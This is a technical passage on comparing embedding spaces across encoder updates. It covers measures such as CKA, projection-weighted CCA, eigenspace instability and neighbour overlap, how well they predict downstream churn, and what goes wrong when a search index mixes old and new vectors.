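Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one weighted sum of the old coordinates and one of the new coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the items. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. A plain average counts trivial directions as much as important ones. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, developed projection-weighted CCA to separate signal from noise:

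projection-weighted CCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the vector of the items' scores on the i-th weighted sum of old coordinates, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the old embedding. The weights come only from the old embedding, so swapping the two encoders can change the result.

The score is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one embedding into the other. Otherwise, as Kornblith and colleagues note, rotating an embedding can change the score, because the weights are sums of absolute values along the coordinate axes. For the six listings, the score is 0.941, and rotating all the old vectors by 45 degrees raises it to 0.955.

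Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible linear map. They reason that such maps can change relative distances, and that networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their directions of greatest variance. A measure used for a search index should follow this advice, because stretching one axis can reorder the results. If the embeddings feed a linear classifier that will be retrained, a measure unaffected by such stretching makes more sense.

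| Measure | Changes that do not affect it | Result for identical spaces | Result for the six listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw cosine | scaling | 1 | −0.14 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | rotation, scaling, any change that keeps each item's neighbours | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean cosine after Procrustes alignment | rotation, scaling | 1 | 0.93 |
| PIP loss | rotation | 0 | 2.79 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, scaling, an added constant | 1 | 0.84 |
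| Projection-weighted CCA | scaling, an added constant, invertible linear maps of the new vectors | 1 | 0.94 |
| Eigenspace overlap | any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.93 |

All the results in the last column describe the same update, so a threshold such as 0.9 means something different for each measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) implements 24 such measures and notes that there is no general ground truth for how similar two embedding spaces are.

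### The expected disagreement between two linear models

Leszczynski and colleagues derived another measure, eigenspace instability, by asking how much the outputs of two linear regressions would differ if both were fitted to the same labels, one using the old embeddings and the other using the new ones.

1. Let y be the vector of labels for the n items. Linear regression chooses the weights w that minimise ‖Xw − y‖², which are w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.
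2. Substituting X = USVᵀ gives the fitted values Xw = UUᵀy. The stretch S and the rotation V cancel out. Geometrically, UUᵀ projects y onto the patterns of scores that the embedding can produce, so the fitted values are the closest such pattern to the labels.
3. The model fitted on the new embeddings outputs ŨŨᵀy. With P = UUᵀ and P̃ = ŨŨᵀ, the difference between the two models' outputs is (P − P̃)y.
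4. Suppose the labels are random, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P, and the expected squared difference is

E‖(P − P̃)y‖² = tr((P − P̃)²Σ) = tr((P + P̃ − 2P̃P)Σ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

5. Dividing by the expected squared size of the labels, E‖y‖² = tr(Σ), gives the measure:

eigenspace instability = tr((P + P̃ − 2P̃P)Σ) / tr(Σ)

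The result depends only on the two projections and the label covariance. If the labels are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ², then Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and tr(Σ) = nσ². With d coordinates in both embeddings, tr(P) = tr(P̃) = d and tr(P̃P) = ‖UᵀŨ‖², so the variance cancels and

eigenspace instability = 2(d − ‖UᵀŨ‖²) / n

The instability equals 2d/n × (1 − eigenspace overlap). In the example, ‖UᵀŨ‖² is 1.855, so the instability is 2 × (2 − 1.855)/6 = 0.048. The expected squared difference between the two models' outputs is therefore about 5% of the expected squared size of the labels.

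Uncorrelated labels are unrealistic because similar listings tend to have similar labels. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 items, the formula cannot exceed 0.154, since a linear model can reproduce only a small part of a random pattern. Leszczynski and colleagues instead used Σ = (EEᵀ)^α + (ẼẼᵀ)^α, where E and Ẽ are the largest uncompressed embeddings from the two training datasets. This makes labels vary most along the embeddings' strongest directions, and a larger α strengthens this effect. They chose α = 3 using validation data from their downstream tasks. The calculation does not require storing an n × n matrix, and its running time grows with nd².

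The derivation is exact only for ordinary linear regression on the items used for fitting. It does not cover new items, nonlinear models or the common penalty on large weights. Stretching an axis does matter under that penalty, and Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes a related measure, GULP, that includes such a penalty. The derivation also averages over imagined labels, but a team with real labels can calculate ‖(P − P̃)y‖²/‖y‖² for its own task.

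A difference in scores also doesn't measure churn, because whether a listing's decision changes depends on both the size of the difference and how close the score was to the threshold.

### Averages can hide a local change

Suppose the team aligns the embeddings of 10,000 listings and finds a mean cosine of 0.99 between old and new vectors. An update that turns every vector by 8 degrees could produce this result, and so could one that moves 100 listings to unrelated positions and leaves the rest where they were.

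| | Every listing moves a little | 1% of listings move completely |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Median cosine | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cosine at the 0.5th percentile | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Listings with a cosine below 0.9 | 0 | 100 |

As with negative flips, the harm from the second update depends on which listings the 100 are.

Mean neighbour overlap would hardly reveal the problem either. If the 100 listings had been scattered throughout the collection, they would lose nearly all their old neighbours and the other listings would lose about 1% of theirs, leaving the mean near 0.98. If the 100 listings had formed a tight group and moved together, they would remain each other's neighbours, and the overlap could stay close to 1 even for them, although their similarity to the other 9,900 listings would have changed.

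CKA can also overstate a change. Klabunde and colleagues report that Davari and colleagues reduced CKA from 1 to almost 0 by moving a single item far enough away, without making the classes harder to separate. Encoders that scale every vector to length 1 limit this effect, because no item can move very far.

The team can avoid relying on averages by keeping a value for every item. Neighbour overlap and the cosine after alignment already provide one. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, developed a per-item counterpart to CKA, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). For each item, it takes the list of dot products with all the reference items in the old space and the same list in the new space, and calculates the cosine between the two lists:

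PNKA(i) = cos(Kᵢ, K̃ᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is row i of XXᵀ and K̃ᵢ is row i of X̃X̃ᵀ, both calculated after centring the columns.

Kolling and colleagues applied PNKA to pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Earlier work had found CKA values above 0.9 for such pairs. Most of the 10,000 test images also had high PNKA, but an average of 710 scored below 0.85. Some badly matched items are therefore normal even when the data and settings stay the same, so a tester has to compare the distribution of PNKA scores for an update with the distribution for the old model retrained from different initial weights.

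A useful report gives the median, several low percentiles and the number of items below a fixed value, alongside the same figures for the rerun. Breaking these down by product category shows whether the losses are concentrated in particular categories, and inspecting the lowest-scoring listings may show what they have in common.

### Choosing the reference set

The choice of reference items can change the result as much as the choice of measure. Leszczynski and colleagues trained embeddings for 400,000 words but compared only the 10,000 most frequent, because this took less computation and their downstream tasks mostly used common words. Their results don't cover how rare words moved. A random sample of marketplace listings would similarly contain too few items from rare but important categories, so the team should add extra items from those categories and report their results separately.

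The features that encoders might use also have to vary independently in the reference set. If every face in the set has both hair and eyes, a model that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes can appear more alike than they are. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which measured similarity fell sharply when synthetic images broke the connection between features.

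Standard CKA is high even for unrelated embeddings when there are too few items, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes. For two independent sets of n random vectors with d normally distributed coordinates, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 3,072 coordinates, that is about 0.75 for 1,000 items, 0.24 for 10,000 and 0.03 for 100,000. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

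Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all full-rank embeddings when they have at least as many coordinates as there are items. Procrustes alignment can also overfit when there are few items, because a rotation can match any set of perpendicular unit vectors to any other set of the same size, up to as many vectors as there are coordinates. Fitting the rotation on half the items and measuring the distance on the rest reveals this overfitting.

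Local and global measures also differ in how stable they are across samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and recalculated CKA on each. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises nearby pairs still varied slightly more with 30,000.

Shuffling provides a baseline for any of these measures. The team pairs each old vector with the new vector of a randomly chosen listing and recalculates the score, which shows what unrelated embeddings would score. Klabunde and colleagues applied this baseline to Procrustes distance and found that, for 1,000 items, the distance increased with the number of dimensions until that number reached 1,000. Raw distances are therefore not comparable between encoders with different numbers of dimensions. The team can judge the size of the update's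 score by comparing it with the shuffled score and the score from a same-recipe rerun.

### Choosing k

For a search index, k should match the number of results users see. If the page shows ten listings, k = 10 measures changes to that page. With a small k, each item's overlap can take only a few values, and it can change a lot when two nearly equidistant neighbours swap places. A large k hides local changes. In the example with six listings, the overlap is 0.83 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 2, but for k = 5 it is always 1, because every other listing counts as a neighbour. Two unrelated spaces with n items have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1).

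The number of items searched also affects the comparison. A hose's nearest neighbours may be other garden products in a sample of 10,000 listings, but among ten million they may all be almost identical hoses, and a tiny change can alter their order. The team can reduce computation by looking up neighbours for only a sample of items, as Leszczynski and colleagues did with 1,000 words, while still searching the whole collection for those neighbours.

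A single outlier can also distort the overlap. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes how it can become a "hub" that enters the neighbour lists of a large share of items and displaces their real neighbours. The effect depends on the similarity function. With dot products, a very long vector can rank highly for many items, so the team should compute the overlap with the same similarity function that its search index uses.

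### When the encoders have different dimensions

Neighbour overlap, CKA and PIP loss work without adjustment when the new encoder's vectors have a different number of dimensions, because they use how items relate to each other within each space. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) defined PIP loss to handle this case. Projection-weighted CCA also works with different dimensions.

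Procrustes alignment requires both sets of vectors to have the same number of dimensions. If they differ, the team can add zeros to the shorter vectors, which leaves their distances and angles unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues list principal component analysis as an alternative. It reduces the longer vectors to their directions of greatest variance, so it could remove the change the team is looking for.

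Eigenspace overlap can compare embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, but the score cannot exceed the smaller number divided by the larger. If a 768-dimensional encoder replaces a 384-dimensional one, the maximum score is 0.5, even if a linear model could learn everything from the new embedding that it could from the old one.

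## Do comparisons of embeddings predict what happens downstream?

A similarity score helps judge an update only if it tends to be low when search results or predictions change a lot. To test this, researchers calculate the score for many pairs of embeddings and count how many downstream outputs differ within each pair. They check whether the least similar pairs also have the most changed outputs, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both quantities put the pairs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

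### Word embeddings trained a year apart

Leszczynski and colleagues ran this test on word embeddings trained on two complete copies of Wikipedia, collected about a year apart, with roughly 4.5 billion tokens each. They trained the embeddings with GloVe, matrix completion and CBOW, a form of word2vec. For each method, they tried six sizes, from 25 to 800 coordinates, and six levels of precision, from 1 to 32 bits per coordinate.

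They then froze the embeddings and trained separate downstream models on the older and newer versions. They used linear classifiers for sentiment tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and recurrent neural networks for entity recognition, which labels the names of people, places and organisations in a text. A good measure should predict the churn between the two downstream models.

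The table gives the range of results across three tasks and three training methods. The last column shows how often a measure was wrong about which of two configurations had less churn (for example, 800 coordinates at 32 bits or 200 at 2 bits). Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

| Measure | Rank correlation with churn | Wrong about the more stable configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.74 to 0.92 | 11–23% |
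| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 to 0.84 | 15–24% |
| Semantic displacement | 0.16 to 0.70 | 24–47% |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.01 to 0.63 | 28–52% |
| PIP loss | −0.40 to 0.56 | 28–64% |

Neighbour overlap had the higher correlation in six of the nine cases, although only eigenspace instability has a mathematical link to downstream disagreement. PIP loss may have done badly because it isn't corrected for scale. Dot products tend to be larger in embeddings with more coordinates, so the loss can rise with size even though larger embeddings usually had less churn.

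The two leading measures had an advantage over the other three because only they have adjustable settings, k for neighbour overlap and α for eigenspace instability. Leszczynski and colleagues chose the values (k = 5 and α = 3) that made each measure correlate best with churn on validation data from the same downstream tasks.

A more serious limitation for the marketplace is that the configurations differed in size and precision. The marketplace's encoder probably produces vectors of the same size in every release, and the team wants to know whether this month's update will cause more churn than last month's. Part of the correlation may arise because small, low-precision embeddings are unstable, in which case the correlation would be weaker among updates that all have the same vector size.

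Another test removed some of this variation by comparing only configurations that used the same amount of memory. The configuration with the best neighbour overlap had, on average, 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more churn than the most stable one. For eigenspace instability, the gap was 0.3 to 1.4 points. Semantic displacement did about as well as these two on CBOW embeddings, but its gap reached 3.7 points with matrix completion.

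Leszczynski and colleagues also rotated each pair of embeddings into alignment before training the downstream models, because early experiments suggested that this reduced churn. A fully optimised linear regression gives the same outputs whatever the rotation, but actual training starts from particular weights and may stop before reaching the optimum. A team that skips the alignment could therefore see more churn than Leszczynski and colleagues did.

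### Larger embeddings were more stable

Churn in these experiments fell by about 1.3 percentage points each time the memory per word doubled. Churn ranged from 3.6% to 25.9%, so this was a relative reduction of 5% to 37%. Extra precision helped slightly more than extra coordinates, but storing more than 4 bits per coordinate made little further difference. This reduction could be useful, since Leszczynski and colleagues saw 15% of predictions change on a sentiment task after adding only 1% more training data.

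The benefit of larger embeddings levelled off at about 1,000 bits per word. A modern encoder with 768 coordinates at 32 bits each uses 24,576 bits per vector, so if the same limit applied, enlarging its vectors would not help. Compressing them to one bit per coordinate would reduce them to 768 bits, which is within the range where size mattered.

The pattern also held for embeddings of a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. The downstream task was to rank candidate facts, and Leszczynski and colleagues measured instability by how often a fact's rank changed by more than ten places between versions. Doubling the memory reduced instability by 7–19% in relative terms.

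Larger embeddings could also reduce churn in BERT, but less consistently. Leszczynski and colleagues trained small, three-layer versions on about 200 million tokens from each copy of Wikipedia and put linear classifiers on top. They suggest that BERT's training is itself unstable. The experiment tested the effect of size and precision, not whether comparing embeddings predicts churn, so the high correlations in the table cover only embeddings with one fixed vector per word.

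### Reacting to lost information but not to a new seed

Ding and colleagues proposed that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a model can do and insensitive to other changes. They first treated a new random seed as a harmless change and the loss of information from an embedding as a harmful one.

They removed information gradually by deleting principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them, from the last layer of BERT-base. They started with the components of least variance and trained a linear classifier on what remained to recognise positive and negative sentences. With all 768 components, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

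A measure passed its detection threshold when it reported a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained with different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Components left | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

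A team that raised an alarm only when CKA showed more change than a rerun would therefore have missed an accuracy loss of up to 17 points. This happens because CKA depends on the directions of greatest variance. If two embeddings vary in the same directions, CKA weights each direction roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its standard deviation.

Projection-weighted CCA reacted earliest to deletions but also strongly to changes in random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better on this test, rating the two seventh layers as more alike than layers three positions apart in one model. Procrustes distance did so only when the layers in one model were four or five positions apart.

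Ding and colleagues then tested more broadly whether the distance between two models' embeddings correlated with the difference in their accuracy. They compared each model with the most accurate one in the group. The table shows the rank correlations for language models. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, and the two stress tests involve antonyms and numbers.

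| What varied between models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

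The high correlations at the top of the table come from drastic changes, such as using layer 3 in place of layer 12. The last two rows are closer to what happens when a company retrains an encoder from scratch, and the measures were of little use in those cases. On the number test, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. For image classifiers that differed only in training seed, the correlation with accuracy on distorted photographs was also low, at 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

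The HANS result also shows that models fine-tuned with different seeds can behave differently, which weakens the case for a measure that ignores seeds. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60% across seeds, and all three measures detected part of this variation using only embeddings of ordinary sentences. A measure that ignored such differences would be better suited to testing whether new data or settings caused a change than to testing whether the new model behaves differently from the deployed one.

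These correlations are also limited for detecting regressions because they concern differences in accuracy, and two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many items.

### Results across 24 measures

In one test from the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained classifiers that differed only in their seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar final-layer embeddings also gave more different class probabilities for individual inputs. The table shows the rank correlations for one model and dataset of each type. A positive value means the measure put the pairs in roughly the right order.

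| Measure | BERT, text | ResNet-18, images | GraphSAGE, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (as Jaccard similarity) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Mean cosine after alignment | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| PIP loss | 0.24 | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| Eigenspace overlap | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

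Even the best of these correlations are well below those for word embeddings. One reason may be that the models differed only in their seeds, so there was less variation to predict. Another is that training changed the encoder and the final classification layer together. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a difference in predictions may come from the classifier rather than the embeddings.

The negative values are more worrying than the low ones. BERT models with higher similarity scores under projection-weighted CCA tended to differ more in their outputs, which would have misled a team that relied on the measure.

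Four of ReSi's six tests compare embeddings that should differ because the models were trained differently or the embeddings come from different layers. For example, the researchers trained some models on correct labels and others on partly or fully random ones, then checked whether a measure could tell the groups apart. On BERT, the aligned cosine scored 0.99 out of 1 and neighbour overlap scored 0.35. The order was reversed on images, where neighbour overlap scored 1.00 and the aligned cosine 0.45.

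No measure did best everywhere. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Neighbour-based measures did well on graph models, and Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for image models. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation. Distance correlation compares the distances between items in one space with those in the other, and can detect nonlinear relationships.

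Small choices in the calculation mattered too. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, only one of which first scales each set of embeddings to the same total size. On GraphSAGE, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. On BERT, the correlation was 0.40 with scaling and 0.49 without it. A team therefore has to record both the measure it used and how it prepared the embeddings.

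### Similar embeddings, different search results

For search, the relevant outcome is which items an index returns. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024) compared 19 text encoders on five search collections. For each pair of encoders, they calculated CKA on the stored passages and the Jaccard similarity of the first ten results for 25 queries. The table shows some of the most similar pairs. The CKA values are averages over all five collections, the Jaccard similarities are for the NFCorpus collection, and the last column converts those similarities into an approximate number of shared results.

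| Encoders | CKA | Jaccard similarity of top ten | Shared results out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large and mxbai-large | 0.99 | 0.83 | 9 |
| UAE-Large and bge-large | 0.99 | 0.68 | 8 |
| gte-large and mxbai-large | 0.93 | 0.47 | 6 |
| gte-small and bge-small | 0.93 | 0.31 | 5 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and -small | 0.90 | 0.42 | 6 |

Up to half of the results were different despite a CKA of 0.93. Even at 0.99, users would see one or two new results on a page of ten.

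A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* helps to explain this. Suppose the new encoder keeps the squared distances between items but adds independent noise to each. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the distances have overall spread ς, then

CKA ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

Adding noise a tenth as large as the overall spread lowers CKA only to 0.995. But the distances from a listing to its tenth- and fiftieth-nearest neighbours may differ by much less than that, so the noise would reorder them. CKA mostly measures whether items that were far apart are still far apart, so it can miss changes in the small differences among the closest items that a page of search results depends on.

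Treny Ortega (2026) found the same contrast on a larger scale in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, which compared ten encoders on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 research papers. CKA between encoders was 0.94 for the average embeddings of 26 disciplines, each computed from 256 papers, but about 0.63 for individual papers within a discipline. Two encoders shared only 30% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours from the same discipline and period. A team that compared only the average embedding of each product category could similarly conclude that little had changed, even though most listings had new neighbours.

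CKA still indicated which pairs of encoders were more alike. Across the 45 pairs in Treny Ortega's study, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.92, although the pairs are not independent because each encoder appears in nine of them. The result suggests that CKA could help a team choose between candidate encoders, even though the team cannot use it to predict how many search results will change.

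Search results from different encoders also tend to overlap less in larger collections. In Caspari and colleagues' study, the results from OpenAI's larger model and the open encoder SFR-Embedding-Mistral had a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 on a collection of 5,000 scientific documents, but only 0.18 on the largest collection, of 171,000 documents. The collections also differed in subject matter, so size may not be the only cause. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), which studied systems that supply search results to a language model, found that pairs of encoders shared about half of their top 50 documents and ranked the shared ones very differently.

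All three studies compared separately developed encoders. Successive versions of one encoder may well agree more, particularly if the new version starts from the old one's weights.

### Low similarity without a change in function

CKA can also fall when the downstream system is unaffected. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it is often easy to change CKA without substantially changing what a model does. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari's team could even modify several layers of a network to reach CKA scores chosen in advance while keeping its function almost the same.

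Repeated features can have this effect as well. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function although the CKA between their internal vectors is close to zero. Two uncorrelated features with equal variance are enough to see why. Suppose the old embedding contains m copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the new embedding contains one copy of the first and m of the second. Then

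CKA = 2m / (m² + 1)

which is 0.2 for m = 10 and 0.02 for m = 100. A retrained linear classifier can produce the same scores from either embedding, because it only has to divide a feature's weight among the copies.

This low CKA score would be a false alarm for the classifier but a correct warning for the search index, because the cosine similarity between listings depends almost entirely on the first feature in the old embedding and on the second feature in the new one.

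A measure that allows for retraining may also fail to show whether two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues examined how well linear regression could predict one network's internal vectors from another's. In their simulations with linear networks, the quality of the prediction depended mainly on the type of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

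High similarity is generally more informative than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* measured how often the accuracy supported by one representation was at least 95% of that supported by another. This became practically certain as similarity approached 1, but it was also frequent when similarity was low. The result depends on using a similarity measure that matches the downstream system. It also concerns only accuracy, so two classifiers that meet the 95% criterion could still disagree on many individual items.

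### Predicting which items will flip

Even a reliable average would not show which listings are at risk. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which test items were at risk when language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were updated. They studied five updates within model families, such as Llama 3 to 3.1, and a sixth, from Llama 2 to 3, in which the new model was far stronger. The six test sets covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

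Their baseline was the new model's confidence in its own answer. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that stayed right, so guessing gives 0.5. They then added a second signal and checked whether the AUROC improved on items not used for fitting.

One of these signals was representation drift, 1 minus the cosine between the old and new models' final-layer vectors for the same text. Both vectors must have the same number of dimensions, so Sheng and Lu could calculate it for only three of the five main updates. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of confidence alone, followed by the change after adding representation drift at the last token.

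| Test | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.83 / +0.009 | 0.82 / +0.041 | 0.83 / −0.046 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.66 / −0.008 | 0.67 / +0.004 | 0.70 / −0.020 |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 0.65 / −0.009 | 0.69 / −0.002 | 0.78 / +0.009 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.61 / +0.025 | 0.63 / −0.006 | 0.57 / +0.013 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.76 / −0.063 | 0.70 / −0.138 | 0.75 / −0.010 |
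| MBPP (programming) | 0.76 / −0.020 | 0.79 / −0.023 | 0.66 / −0.041 |

The score improved in only six of the 18 cases, and never by more than 0.041. The clearest exception was Qwen on MATH, where a variant that averaged the vectors over the whole answer raised the score by 0.135.

This is weak evidence against comparing embeddings in general, because Sheng and Lu's measure is the raw cosine, which a harmless rotation can lower. Per-item measures that rotation does not affect, such as neighbour overlap, might do better, but the experiment did not include them.

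Comparing outputs worked better on some tasks. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, using the difference between the two models' answer probabilities raised the score by 0.13 to 0.18. This is to be expected, because an item that the old model got right becomes a negative flip exactly when the answer changes. On MATH and the programming tests, comparing how the two models rated the words of the same answer improved the score most often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

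These scores also depend on knowing which items the old model got right, which teams usually don't know for a live system. Without that information, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence also marks the many questions that both models get wrong.

Sheng and Lu nevertheless tried using the signals to prevent regressions through selective fallback, in which the old model answers the 10% of requests that look riskiest and the new model handles the rest. Choosing requests at random would catch about 10% of the negative flips. The table compares choosing requests by a signal based on differences between the versions with choosing them by the new model's confidence.

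| Update and test | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Using the old model's answers can lower accuracy because it also undoes improvements. For Gemma, the net gain was only three correct answers on HumanEval's 164 problems. Sending 16 problems to the old model repaired five of the 17 negative flips but lost two correct answers. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing which had worked, so they describe the trial as a proof of concept. Comparing versions also requires both models to process each request before the system can decide which answer to use.

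### Matching the measure to the downstream system

For a search index, the best measure is the overlap of the first k results on real queries, because it measures changes in search results directly. Overlap between the neighbours of stored listings can substitute when no query log is available, but short queries may change differently from long product descriptions. In either case, the team should search the full collection. For a system that merges listings above a fixed similarity, the team should count the pairs that cross the threshold.

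For a linear classifier that the company will retrain, neighbour overlap and eigenspace instability are the best-supported measures, based on evidence from word embeddings. But such a classifier is often quick enough to train that the team can fit one to each version and count the predictions that change. The embedding measures are more useful to a team that maintains an encoder for many other teams and has no access to their labels or models. For one sentiment task, Leszczynski and colleagues took 43 hours to train the downstream models on a GPU and 15 hours to calculate all the measures on CPUs.

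If the classifier keeps its old weights, the rotation-independent measures are unsuitable. Running the classifier on the new embeddings takes little time and shows which decisions change.

Downstream behaviour is hardest to predict from embeddings under full fine-tuning, when the downstream team trains the encoder further for its own task. In ReSi's example for BERT, neighbour overlap after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.54 with differences in output, and Ding and colleagues found almost no relationship with accuracy on the number test. Comparing embeddings before fine-tuning is even less direct, because fine-tuning can change them again. The team therefore has to fine-tune both versions and compare their outputs.

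None of these experiments tested whether a measure predicts negative flips across successive releases of one text encoder, which is the evidence the marketplace most needs. Leszczynski and colleagues related the measures to churn for word embeddings, and ReSi did so for classifiers that differed only in seed. Caspari and colleagues and Treny Ortega used modern text encoders but compared different products.

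A team can start collecting this evidence from models it already has. Four same-recipe reruns and the deployed version make ten pairs, and for each pair the team can record neighbour overlap, CKA and the churn of its own downstream systems. Each model appears in four pairs, so the correlation between embedding similarity and churn is less reliable than it would be from ten pairs with no models in common. Adding past releases would show whether the correlation also holds when the training data changes.

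## What breaks when old and new embeddings are used together?

Comparisons that allow for rotation show what will change once the company has re-embedded every listing. Until then, the search index may hold vectors from the old encoder while queries arrive from the new one. The failure develops in four steps:

1. The old encoder embedded the listings months ago, and the index still stores those vectors.
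2. The company deploys the new encoder, which embeds each incoming query.
3. The index computes the cosines between the new query vector and the old listing vectors without raising an error.
4. The index returns the ten listings with the highest cosines.

These cosines multiply coordinates that no longer correspond. In the earlier example with four listings, the new encoder rotated every vector by 90 degrees. If a shopper's query has the same text as listing A, its new vector is (−0.6, 0.8). That vector has a cosine of 0 with A's old vector, but 0.96 with the old vector for C, an unrelated listing. The index ranks C first, with a score that would normally indicate an excellent match.

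The scores are more likely to be low when the embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036, so the best of a million listings would score about 0.18 by chance. The results page still fills up, because the index returns the ten highest-scoring listings however low their scores are.

In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested two independently trained face-recognition models together. The old model identified 59.34% of faces when it embedded both the queries and the stored images, and the new model identified 76.88%. When the new model embedded the queries and the old model embedded the stored images, the rate was 0.0%.

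Sometimes the failure is only partial. In one test, which involved recognising the same pedestrian in different pictures, mean average precision (a ranking score, here out of 100) was 26.7 across versions, compared with 42.9 for the old model alone. The two models may have started from the same pre-trained network, which would have given them partly matching coordinates. Partial failures are harder to notice because many results are still right.

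### A partly re-embedded index

If engineers replace vectors in a live index one by one, the index contains both old and new vectors until they finish. It also becomes mixed if they switch encoders for new listings but forget to re-embed the stored ones.

A query embedded with the new model might have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a relevant listing that has a new vector, but close to zero with every old vector. Re-embedded listings then take nearly all the top places. If the re-embedding job has processed a random 30% of listings, shoppers can find only about 30% of the relevant ones, and listings that still have old vectors almost never appear in search results, which hurts their sellers.

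An index that mixes old and new vectors can cause errors even when the encoders are designed to work together. *Neighborhood Consensus Contrastive Learning for Backward-Compatible Representation* (2021) explains that a new query must be closer to relevant items than to irrelevant ones, whichever encoder produced each item's vector. If cosine similarity tends to be higher between two new vectors than between a new and an old one, an irrelevant item that has been re-embedded can outrank a relevant item that hasn't. A test on an index with only old vectors would miss this error.

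Keeping old and new vectors in separate indexes, each searched with its own encoder, avoids invalid comparisons. But the two result lists still need merging, and their scores may be on different scales. Zhao and colleagues tested a method called window re-ranking, which scores every result with the new encoder. It first retrieves, say, 50 candidates using the old encoder and index. It then uses the new encoder to embed the query and any candidates that don't yet have new vectors, and ranks all the candidates.

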